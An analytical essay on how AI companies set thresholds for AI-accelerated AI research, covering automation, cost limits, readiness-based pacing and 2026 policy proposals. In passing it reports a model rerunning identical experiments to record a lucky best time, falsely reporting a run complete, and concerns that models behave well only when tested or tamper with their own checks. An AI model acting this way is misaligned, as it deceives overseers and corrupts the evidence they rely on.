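Anthropic's revision made its policy stricter about sabotage and more permissive about research labour. The sabotage threshold now covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets and moderate autonomy. Anthropic believes that several of its past models would meet this definition. It set the acceleration threshold at replacing its whole research staff or doubling the pace of progress, which is a much higher bar than a single junior researcher.

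Anthropic kept asking its staff about junior researchers anyway. For Mythos Preview, one of 18 respondents thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for a junior researcher, and four gave it an even chance of becoming one with three months' work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, but this time it didn't talk to them.

| Model | Respondents | Already a replacement | Likely, or an even chance, within three months | After follow-up |
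|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly heavy users | 0 | no separate figure | no follow-up reported |
| Opus 4.6 | 16, wider range of roles | 2 | 3 | Anthropic counted none, METR counted one unclear |
| Mythos Preview | 18 | 1 | 4 | no follow-up |

Anthropic considered the Mythos answers consistent with the model not being a replacement for a human researcher. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos the System Card*, thought this was the wrong question. As a commenter restated his point, Anthropic should have asked whether the answers ruled out the model being a replacement, and they don't seem to. Zvi is right if the burden of proof still lies with the company, as it did under the old policy.

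By then, Anthropic's main evidence was its experience of using the model every day. Its Responsible Scaling Officer judged from conversations with employees, and from watching research in progress, that Mythos Preview wasn't close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. The company called this an informed decision but conceded that its basis was hard to explain to others. *Claude Opus 4.8 the System Card*, an online review of a later model's documentation, considers the new threshold too high and asks Anthropic to disclose it publicly if a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one. This would be easy for the company to do, and outsiders have no good way to find out themselves.

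### Why a person makes a poor unit

A threshold of this kind measures AI against a human researcher, but AI skills are too uneven for the comparison to fit. Using an experimental set of tools, Opus 4.6 made low-level code run 427 times faster. Anthropic had equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work. Staff reported that, with some help, the model sometimes took less than a day to finish a task that would take a junior colleague a week. But they also complained that it didn't favor simple solutions, overlooked consequences that the tests didn't cover, and lost track of large codebases.

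Mythos Preview had both stronger results and worse mistakes. It passed every test that Anthropic estimated would take an expert up to eight hours, and two of the three estimated at 40 hours. Yet in one session it reported that a training run was complete because it had mistaken the target for the current progress. In another, it correctly told a user that Anthropic's API accepts two user messages in a row, then claimed the opposite with equal confidence, and discovered the error only when the user asked it to run a simple test.

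Most junior researchers would avoid such mistakes but couldn't do the optimisation work. An average over such uneven skills means very little, while under a definition that requires full automation, the result depends on the model's worst skill. *Claude Opus 4.8 the System Card* notes that the later model's shortcomings mostly fall into a few categories, such as making things up, ignoring instructions and skipping quick checks. If Anthropic fixed these faults, the remaining gap with a human researcher might close suddenly. But fixing them may be difficult, since at the time of Mythos Preview, several Anthropic employees had already been working full-time on such problems for months.

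The AI side of the comparison can also change, because a model's performance depends on its tools. Opus 4.6's 427-fold speedup was more than twice what it achieved with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its work. Most of the people who tested Opus 4.5 would rather have given up the new model than Claude Code, so Anthropic concluded that the tool contributed more to their productivity than the model did. A better tool can therefore make a verdict on a model out of date. The three-month window in the later surveys partly allowed for this, but METR especially doubted that employees could predict how much more a model they had barely used could do with better tools.

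The human job also changes as juniors hand most of their coding to an AI and spend more of their time choosing tasks for it and checking the results. AI R&D-4 didn't tie the comparison to a date, so an AI that could do everything a junior did in 2024 might still fail to do a junior's job in 2026, because that job would increasingly consist of whatever AI couldn't do. The threshold would therefore become harder to meet as models improved. The surveys are compatible with this. Five of 16 respondents gave Opus 4.6 at least an even chance of replacing a junior soon, and five of 18 said the same of the much more capable Mythos Preview, but these samples are too small to show whether the threshold really shifted.

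OpenAI's 2024 baseline prevents part of this drift, because the standard doesn't rise when researchers get used to their AI tools and forget how slowly they worked before. But the comparison becomes more hypothetical every year, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether the imaginary assistant is also an engineer from 2024 or one who uses current AI.

Finally, a company can run thousands of copies of a model, and these don't behave like thousands of employees. Suppose a model succeeds at a task only once in ten attempts, but the company can cheaply check each result. The chance that at least one of *n* copies succeeds is

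1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the chance that a single copy succeeds. With *p* = 0.1 and 30 copies, it is 96%. An employee with a success rate of one in ten wouldn't last long, but 30 such copies are a reliable worker on that task. Anthropic ran each of its automated tests 30 times for Opus 4.6 and usually reported the best score. This is a sensible way to estimate what many copies could do, but it says little about whether one of them could replace a colleague.

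The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and the check is sound. When neither is true, more attempts can produce a better score without better work. In one optimisation task, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them on identical code, in search of a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had written in its notes that the typical time was about 7.58.

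Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. If a model can't set priorities, neither can any of its 10,000 copies, so a company that counted each copy as an employee would overestimate its new workforce. The company could also underestimate it. A model that fails at a fifth of a junior's tasks doesn't meet AI R&D-4, but it might supply more labour on the other four fifths than the whole human staff.

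### Acceleration without a replacement

METR's more basic objection was that AI could dramatically speed up progress without fully automating research. AI systems might do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction. Such a system might well count as a junior researcher, so it could have met the AI R&D-4 threshold. But it would not be a superhuman research scientist, and could not replace a laboratory's senior staff.

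Anthropic thought such a case unlikely when it assessed Mythos Preview. It argued that because so much talent and compute already went into improving its models, a dramatic acceleration would require either AI that could replace many senior researchers or extreme ability in some core area of AI research, which its staff would readily notice.

METR found that the pace at Anthropic had nearly doubled by October 2026 while people still controlled the research, which counts against this expectation. OpenAI's leading indicator requires even more than the ability to fill senior roles, so it could easily be met only after the acceleration it is meant to warn of.

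## Thresholds set at full automation of AI research

Anthropic used to compare its models to a junior researcher but now compares them to its whole research staff. To meet the current threshold, the models would have to be able to "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. Google has a similar level for replacing research teams, and OpenAI equates its Critical threshold with fully automated AI research.

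The case for setting the threshold at full automation is that people limit the pace of research as long as they do any necessary part of it. Suppose a person has to judge the result of each experiment before the next one can start, and can judge ten a day. A laboratory with 500 such people can get through at most 5,000 experiments a day, however fast its AI systems design and run them. Hiring raises the limit, but finding and training researchers takes months or years. Once AI can do the judging too, the laboratory can add AI researchers as fast as it can add chips, and can upgrade all of them at once with each new model.

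On this view, removing the last human step changes the kind of growth as well as its speed. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), the company described cheap automation of the whole research process as "potentially enabling hyperbolic growth in AI capabilities". Something that grows exponentially takes the same time over every doubling, while something that grows hyperbolically takes less time over each one. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the time for all of them together is

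1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 years

so a shortage of chips, or some other limit, has to stop the growth before two years are up. The same worry appears in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), according to which a model that did AI research fully autonomously "could set off an intelligence explosion". Whether research would really behave like this depends on whether AI gets better at finding improvements faster than the improvements get harder to find.

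A stolen model is also much more useful if it can fully automate research, which is why Google recommends security level 4 for full automation and only level 3 for acceleration. Google expects acceleration to come from models integrated into workflows, and a thief who takes the weights doesn't get the staff and tools those workflows rely on. A model that can replace any research team needs much less of that support, so anyone with enough chips could use it.

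Another reason for setting the threshold at full automation, which the frameworks don't spell out, is that people who do part of the research also see what is going on. Once no step needs them, a company has to arrange its oversight deliberately.

### How the companies word it

Google's automation level covers a model that can do the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities". "Any team" could mean every team or at least one team. Google presumably means every team, since its reason for level 4 is that such a model could reach far more powerful capabilities in a short time, and automating a single team would hardly allow that.

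OpenAI uses the phrase "fully automated AI R&D" but defines it by either of two indicators, a superhuman research-scientist agent or a fivefold speedup. A laboratory could meet either one without full automation. It could have a superhuman research-scientist agent and still need people to run its training clusters, or it could reach five times its previous pace with people still choosing every project.

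The 2023 version was closer to the idea. It listed as Critical a model that could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and validating a twofold gain in compute efficiency. That is easier to test than anything in the later wording. The example laboratory, whose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, takes about seven and a half months to make such a gain. But a model might find one such gain and be unable to find another. OpenAI noted a similar problem at the level below Critical, where a model might contribute to self-improvement without being able to sustain it.

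| Framework | What AI must be able to do | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Conduct AI research fully autonomously | None |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Automate the whole AI research pipeline | A fraction of human labour costs |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "Fully automated" research, shown by either indicator | None |
| Google, 2026 | Do the work of any team that improves AI capabilities | About the same, all-inclusive |
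| Anthropic, 2026 | Substitute for all research scientists and engineers | Within a factor of 5 |

### What a limit on cost does

Without a limit on cost, a company might have to declare the threshold met because of a system that could do all its research, but at a price nobody would pay. Anthropic sets the limit at a factor of 5, so an AI replacement for a research team that costs $10 million a year counts only if it costs $50 million a year or less.

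It may count soon afterwards, because the price of a given ability falls as methods and chips improve. If the price falls by a factor *f* each year, the time until the system comes within the limit is

months = 12 × ln(*c* / *L*) / ln *f*

where *c* is its present cost and *L* is the limit, both as multiples of the human cost. The table starts from a system at six times the human cost and takes "a fraction" to mean a tenth.

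| Yearly fall in price | Months to 5× (Anthropic) | Months to 1× (Google) | Months to a tenth (Google DeepMind, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 | 31 | 71 |
| 3-fold | 2 | 20 | 45 |
| 10-fold | 1 | 9 | 21 |

It is unclear which row is right. The threefold row would fit the example laboratory if its better methods cut the cost of running a model as much as the cost of training one, and cheaper chips would make the cost fall faster. The choice hardly matters for Anthropic's limit, because in every row the excluded system qualifies within about three months, the shortest interval between the company's Risk Reports. A company with such a system would do better to treat the threshold as met.

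The choice of limit matters far more. In the threefold row, Google's present wording would take effect about two years earlier than its 2024 wording. Anthropic's limit seems the better choice because a threshold is supposed to leave time to prepare, and this one gives about a year and a half between the trigger and the point at which AI labour becomes as cheap as human labour. Google's 2024 limit had some logic, because when AI researchers cost a tenth as much as human ones, a laboratory can buy ten times the research labour with the same money, and growth might then accelerate sharply.

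Which costs a company counts can matter as much as the multiple. Suppose the $10 million team also uses $90 million worth of computing for experiments, and its AI replacement would need the same. On labour alone, the AI costs $60 million, six times as much as the team. With experiments included, it costs $150 million against $100 million, or 1.5 times as much, which Google might consider comparable. Google doesn't list what "all-inclusive" covers, and Anthropic doesn't specify whether its factor of 5 applies to labour alone.

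A limit of this kind also assumes that companies wouldn't pay more. Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) cast some doubt on that. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, about twice as much as in September. If a researcher costs the company $4,000 per working day, or roughly $1 million a year, AI for the researcher at the 90th percentile costs nearly six times as much as employing that researcher. OpenAI's own costs are presumably well below list prices, so the true ratio is lower. Still, a company that spends this much to assist its researchers might pay more than five times their cost to replace them, especially if the replacement did a year's work in a month. Neither Anthropic's limit nor Google's takes speed into account.

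### What counts as all the work

All these definitions leave out much of what AI progress requires. Anthropic's research scientists and engineers and Google's research teams don't manufacture chips or build power stations. At the example laboratory, where growth in compute provides half of all progress, people would still set the pace of that half after AI had taken over the research. The AI systems doing the research would also need chips for their experiments. So the argument that people no longer limit the pace applies only to algorithms and data, and only as far as the supply of chips allows.

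I think the companies are right to leave hardware out of their thresholds. If a threshold required AI to be able to build a chip factory, a laboratory might make years' worth of algorithmic progress before reaching it.

Companies may also keep people in the process by choice. Anthropic, for example, waits 14 days before it allows a new model to help improve later ones, a human step that isn't technically necessary. This wait doesn't affect whether Anthropic's criterion is met, because the criterion depends on what the models could do, not on who currently does the work.

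The hardest parts of research to hand over seem to be choosing what to pursue and judging whether it has worked. The best public evidence is in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data meets data unlike its training data. An AI agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper or being able to look up its findings. The researchers who wrote the paper, and had already spent months on the question, then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

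Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model fees, a separate budget for chips, and access to the web and to several AI reviewers. They did all the engineering, surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

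But the authors gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They objected that the agents had used small or hand-picked sets of examples and drawn sweeping conclusions from a few failed tests. The agent working on the persona question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on the tabular question rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and then, with more than 100 hours left, wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible.

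Each agent could also call on a reviewer that saw only the finished paper. In 15 rounds, the reviewer never accepted a draft, and it noticed many of the faults that the authors later criticized. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding tool, they found most of the same failures. That agent did find a real-world dataset to use, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

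Two questions are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Stronger models have also come out since. Even then, the team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Outsiders may often have this problem, since a company that withholds a dangerous research ability from its customers also withholds it from independent testers.

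For a criterion that requires AI to do everything, though, even a small study is informative, because one missing skill is enough to fail. Here the missing skill was judgement. Price clearly wasn't the obstacle, since the two main runs cost roughly $1,000 and $1,200 in model fees, surely far less than the cost of the months the human authors spent on their papers. Developers may be able to train judgement by using AI reviewers' verdicts as a training signal, which could work if the reviewers can reliably recognise bad research. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both AI papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

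Engineering at a large company is probably harder than engineering for an academic paper. According to OpenAI, its agents in October succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. Across all research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they succeeded 46% of the time, up from 23% in March. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, which would still leave the team with 60% of its people.

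### Acceleration before the last human step

The main objection is the one METR raised against AI R&D-4, that research can speed up dramatically without full automation. It is stronger when the threshold requires automating the work of a whole research staff. Suppose the 500 people who judge experiments in the laboratory also used to write the code. If AI took over the coding, they could spend the whole day judging, and the laboratory could run several times as many experiments with people still judging all of them.

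AI seems to be speeding up research already, before full automation. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday, although an agent's workday may achieve much less than a person's. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled while people still controlled the research is stronger evidence, because it concerns results. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is a system that can set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI could achieve even that without full automation, because people could still be involved.

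The study of the two unpublished papers doesn't count against the objection. Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI research might accelerate without agents that can handle open-ended questions. They don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on such questions and how much consists of improving a known score, which agents already do well. Their results are good evidence that the models they tested couldn't replace a research staff, but weak evidence about how much those models could speed one up.

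Defenders of full automation can reply that it can be combined with other criteria. Anthropic's threshold is met if either its substitution criterion or its pace criterion is met, and Google has a separate level for acceleration. The substitution criterion covers cases that a pace criterion would miss. If a chip shortage held the example laboratory at its usual two units of progress a year, a model that could replace all its researchers wouldn't double the pace, as the pace criterion requires. The model would still meet the substitution criterion, so the laboratory would have its safeguards in place when the chips arrived. A newly trained model that could do all the research but hasn't yet done any would also meet only the substitution criterion.

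I think this reply justifies keeping the criterion, but it doesn't make the criterion an early warning. When Anthropic stated in November that it had met its threshold, it was presumably relying on the pace criterion, since METR had found a month earlier that people were still in charge of the research. The example laboratory could also reach 1.8 times its old pace without meeting either criterion, as long as people still chose the research questions and Anthropic's rules gave no reason to expect a full doubling. At that pace, its effective compute would grow about 52× a year instead of 9×.

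Google's acceleration level might apply to it, because that level requires only that AI progress has substantially accelerated from historical rates. Google no longer gives a figure for "substantially", but in 2024 Google DeepMind gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example. For the example laboratory, that would be the same as Anthropic's doubling.

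## Thresholds set by how far safety work keeps up

A relative threshold compares the speed of AI progress with the developer's safety readiness, meaning how well the developer can evaluate, align, monitor and secure its models at a given time. Suppose two laboratories double their pace, so that each trains a new generation of models every six months instead of every 12. One can test, align and secure a generation in four months, so it understands each generation before it finishes the next. The other needs eight months, so it always has a new model before it understands the old one. Both laboratories would meet Anthropic's doubling threshold, but only the second would meet a relative threshold.

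Speed is dangerous because it leaves people too little time for safety work, and a relative threshold accounts for how much time that work takes. It also gives developers a reason to invest in safety, because doing so lets them go faster before they reach the threshold, which it would not do under a fixed multiple. A developer can also reach a relative threshold without speeding up, if its models become so complex that checking them takes longer.

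The companies already reason this way when they explain why they worry about research acceleration. In 2024, Anthropic was concerned that progress could outpace its ability to address emerging risks. Google has a similar worry about society, and OpenAI about its own oversight. Each company's rationale compares the speed of progress with the speed of the response to it, but its threshold refers only to progress. The company considers readiness later, when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough. This order works if the threshold comes early, but if it comes late, the safeguards may have been inadequate for a long time before anyone had to check.

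In 2025, Davidson suggested that a laboratory work out how fast it could safely advance with its current processes and commit not to go faster. The limit would rise as the processes improved. He allowed an exception for a laboratory that would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

### When safety work falls behind

Call the work of evaluating, aligning and securing a new model its assurance. Suppose the example laboratory ordinarily trains a new generation every 12 months and needs eight months for assurance. Safety work keeps up as long as the laboratory finishes the assurance of one generation before it finishes training the next. The highest pace at which it can do so is

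highest pace = *G* / *A*

where *G* is the ordinary time between generations and *A* is the time that assurance takes. Here it is 12 / 8 = 1.5 times the ordinary pace. If AI tools cut assurance to two months, the limit rises to 12 / 2 = 6 times.

Above the limit, the delay accumulates. At twice the ordinary pace, the laboratory trains a generation every six months. If one team checks the models in order, it falls another two months behind with each generation. It finishes checking the fourth model 14 months after that model was trained, and by then the laboratory has trained two more. A second team would stop the delay from growing, but the laboratory would still train each model's successor two months before the checks on that model were finished.

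The table shows how much faster assurance has to become at each pace. The last column gives the time left between the end of assurance and the next generation, assuming that AI speeds up assurance as much as it speeds up progress.

| Pace | Time between generations | Speedup that assurance needs | Time to spare if assurance speeds up equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 12 months | none | 4 months |
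| 1.5× | 8 months | none | 2.7 months |
| 2× | 6 months | 1.3× | 2 months |
| 3× | 4 months | 2× | 1.3 months |
| 5× | 2.4 months | 3.3× | 0.8 months |
| 6× | 2 months | 4× | 0.7 months |

The laboratory starts with four months to spare, so safety work doesn't have to speed up as much as progress does. If safety work doesn't speed up at all, the laboratory falls behind once progress reaches 1.5× its original speed, so Anthropic's threshold of 2× and OpenAI's of 5× both come too late. If assurance takes only two months, both thresholds come before the laboratory falls behind, so no fixed multiple can be right in both cases.

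At METR's central estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times the earlier pace, the example laboratory would produce a new generation about every 6.3 months. To keep up, it would have to shorten its assurance work from eight months to 6.3. The pace alone doesn't show whether Anthropic itself has kept up.

Assurance can also slow down. More capable models may behave well only because they recognise that they are being tested, and checking them properly then takes more work. If assurance in the example grew from eight to 12 months, the limit would fall to 1×, and any acceleration would put the laboratory behind on assurance.

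### Whether AI speeds up safety work too

Computer security offers the best reason for optimism that safety work can keep up. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems in late 2026, and its own models did much of the finding. A model can search code for flaws around the clock, and an engineer can usually confirm a flaw much faster than find one. Such work should speed up at least as much as the rest of AI research.

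However, the number doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. A count of repaired flaws also doesn't show how many remain, or whether the company's security could now keep out an attacker as capable as its models.

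Other safety work is harder to hand over to AI. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists four uses Amodei sees for extra time: operational improvements (such as better monitoring and isolation of models), alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and testing. Much of the operational work is engineering, which AI agents already do well. Interpretability methods are still limited, and powerful models may evade the tests. Alignment research often consists of open-ended questions. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on such questions did the engineering well but judged their own results badly.

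Because assurance includes all of this, the slowest part limits the gain. Suppose AI does five of the eight months' work four times as fast but can't speed up the other three months. Assurance then takes

3 + 5/4 = 4.25 months

and the laboratory can go 2.8 times as fast as before without falling behind, instead of the six times that a fourfold speedup of all the work would allow. Even if AI did its share instantly, the limit would be 4×.

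A developer can improve the balance between safety and capability research by giving safety researchers a new model first. Anthropic plans to do this during its experimental 14-day wait. After confirming that a new model is safe to use internally, it will use the model for safety and security research while capability research waits, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The wait also gives human researchers time to study the model. Two weeks is a short head start, but it favors safety work, which a simple limit on speed doesn't do.

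Faster assurance is only useful if people can trust it. If a model helps write the tests for itself or its successor, someone has to check that it hasn't tampered with them, and the time this takes counts as part of the assurance time.

### The 2026 proposals

In July 2026, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked for government support for an international effort to create the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). AI Futures Project takes pacing to mean moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Under this definition, the target is a date for each capability level, and a relative threshold would make that date depend on when the safeguards for that level were ready.

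The letter didn't commit its signatories to a particular speed. Dean W. Ball, who signed it, said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". A relative threshold can allow that rate if safety work speeds up enough, but a pace threshold could hardly do so, since it treats a large enough speedup as the problem. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, also quotes another participant in the debate, who liked the idea of a speed limit but had no idea how to measure it.

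OpenAI's Pachocki holds that development should go only as fast as confidence in safety allows. OpenAI has since proposed capability limits, but these are relative thresholds only if better safeguards can raise them.

In September, Amodei (2026) used similar reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call for slower capability gains "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within six to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

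The second reason concerns readiness more than speed. The break-in showed that safeguards were inadequate for models that already existed, so even a laboratory that had stopped accelerating would have had work to catch up on. Amodei also said he had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone, so researchers couldn't have learned much about alignment from them. Now they can, and he thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. On this argument, the value of a slowdown depends on what safety researchers can do with the time, which a fixed multiple doesn't measure.

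The September essay also outlined a system of checkpoints, at which a model that reached a defined capability level would need evidence of specific safety properties before the developer could advance or deploy it. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei also considered limits on training computers and on the use of AI to improve AI, but thought companies might get around these more easily than assessments of a model's behaviour. Another advantage of checkpoints is that nobody has to measure the pace of progress. Development slows down if the evidence takes a long time to gather, and can speed up again once researchers find a faster way to gather it.

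OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed to be worked through, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed an early outline of legislation for companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles:

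| Principle | What the law would require or allow |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Mandatory tests by government or licensed third parties, and a power to block releases, training or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable |
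| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of about 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve its successors |
| Pacing the frontier | A power to block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a certain capability level without matching safety and security |

The last principle is a relative threshold that would let an authority legally enforce the checkpoint, instead of leaving companies to agree on it. The speed limit is a fixed wait, but Mynavi News reports that the responsible agency could extend it, so its length could also depend on readiness.

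In the worked example, the laboratory at twice its old pace trains a generation every six months but needs eight months for assurance. If research stopped completely during each wait, the proposed 60 to 90 days would lengthen the interval to eight or nine months, just enough for assurance to keep up. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would lengthen it only to about six and a half months. In practice, both waits would add less time, because people and older models could continue the research.

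*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) finds Anthropic's 14-day wait wholly inadequate and supposes, for the sake of argument, that a self-improvement takeoff would take six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to roughly 12 to 18 months, much closer to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Amodei called the 14 days an experiment and a small first step, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

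Anthropic's delay to its next model follows the relative principle more closely than the wait does. The company postponed the start of training to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, and says it will postpone again if it isn't satisfied by January. The condition for starting is therefore a level of readiness, which Anthropic judges for itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

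### Measuring readiness

The obvious weakness of a relative threshold is that there is no agreed measure of readiness. Pace is already hard to measure, and readiness is harder. In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of its models misbehaving from "very low" to "low". That judgement may well be honest, but a regulator can't use it to work out how much faster Anthropic could safely go. At OpenAI, the problem affects the response to the threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company never defines what mitigations would meet its Critical standard, so even if a model were clearly found to be Critical, it would still be unclear when development could resume.

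Checkpoints partly address this because they require a list of conditions instead of a single score. Some of the conditions are fairly concrete. RAND's security levels describe what kind of attacker a company can keep out, and testers can measure how often a monitoring system catches a model that tries to cheat. Alignment is harder to measure, since a model that behaves well in every test might still behave badly elsewhere. Limiting the list to measurable conditions would therefore leave out much of the danger.

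A company could also record its assurance time, from the end of training to the last completed check, and publish it alongside the time between its models. Outsiders could then see whether safety work was falling behind. But the company could improve the figure by checking less. If the example laboratory dropped a test that took three months, assurance would fall from eight months to five, and its permitted pace would rise from 1.5× to 2.4× even though its models would be no safer. So someone other than the developer would have to decide which tests count.

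### Who judges whether safety has kept up

A developer that assesses its own readiness can give itself permission to go faster. Other thresholds create the same conflict of interest, but those based on pace or cost give outsiders at least some numbers to dispute. Assessing readiness takes more judgement, which is hardest to check when the company is in a hurry.

Amodei accepts much of this. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company that defects is enough to put the public at risk. Davidson's exception for less cautious competitors has the same problem. It is reasonable for a single company, but if every company believes its rivals are less careful, none slows down. A legal requirement would remove that excuse,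 at least among companies in the same country.

Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve the grading problem by checking from inside a company whether it follows the practices it claims to. They resemble the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks, and they would be free to publish their findings, within limits on confidential and security-sensitive material. This is a serious improvement on reading a company's report afterward, because an evaluator who sees the training process can notice that a team has skipped a check, which nobody could detect from the finished model.

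thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports these measures but doubts that they have teeth. He asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough, and he expects that an unwilling company could game them. He notes that Anthropic has already written one framework to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law, alongside its own scaling policy. He also says that evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access that the laboratories promised, because the companies have intellectual property to hide.

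He is probably right that access alone isn't enough, as METR's redacted October assessment also suggests. The power to block training would matter more. A company that has to convince someone else before it can continue has a reason to provide evidence it would otherwise have a reason to withhold. Amodei's outline would give government that power, subject to a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The time this process takes has to count as part of the assurance.

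### Institutions that don't speed up

Even if AI made every technical check faster, laws and public institutions wouldn't speed up with it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. His proposals face this problem too. Democrats will control both houses of the US Congress from January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed.

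When research speeds up, even a laboratory whose safety work keeps up perfectly has less time to act on the results, as the last column of the table shows. At its ordinary pace, the laboratory has four months between the end of assurance and the next generation. At five times the pace, with assurance also five times as fast, it has 24 days. Managers and regulators don't work five times as fast, but in those 24 days managers have to read the results, argue about them and perhaps cancel a training run, and a regulator may have to hold a hearing.

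The threshold also depends on whose readiness counts. Anthropic's 2024 rationale was mainly about what a developer can handle, while Google's concern extends to society. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* gives better security at biological laboratories as an example of a precaution that pacing could allow time for. An AI company can't make that improvement by itself, however fast its researchers work. If society needed 24 months to adapt to each generation, the limit in the example would be half the ordinary pace. Taken literally, a threshold based on society's readiness might have been crossed years ago, even without AI research assistants.

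Part of the answer is to settle the rules in advance. Congress doesn't have to pass a new law for each model if an existing law specifies the evidence required and lets an agency block a model or extend a wait. The agency would still have to update its tests, but that is faster than legislating. Because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly, companies can meanwhile agree on voluntary standards, as Amodei urges in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Some forms of coordination would need government help, including limited exemptions from antitrust law.

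International agreement would be slower still. According to NDTV Profit, bans on dangerous uses and requirements for safety testing appear more achievable than a worldwide slowdown. It also says any deal would need credible verification, because a country that developed models in secret could gain a decisive advantage. A relative threshold is especially hard for rivals to verify. Inspectors might be able to count chips, but to judge readiness they would need to see the safety work, which may reveal how the models function.

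### If safety work can't catch up

Some critics object that these thresholds assume safety will be ready if people wait long enough. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down doesn't help much and the driver needs to stop.

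A relative threshold can in principle require a stop. As the time needed for assurance grows, the permitted pace falls towards zero, and if nobody knows how to assure the next generation, the laboratory may not train it. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. So he and the critics disagree partly about whether that point has come.

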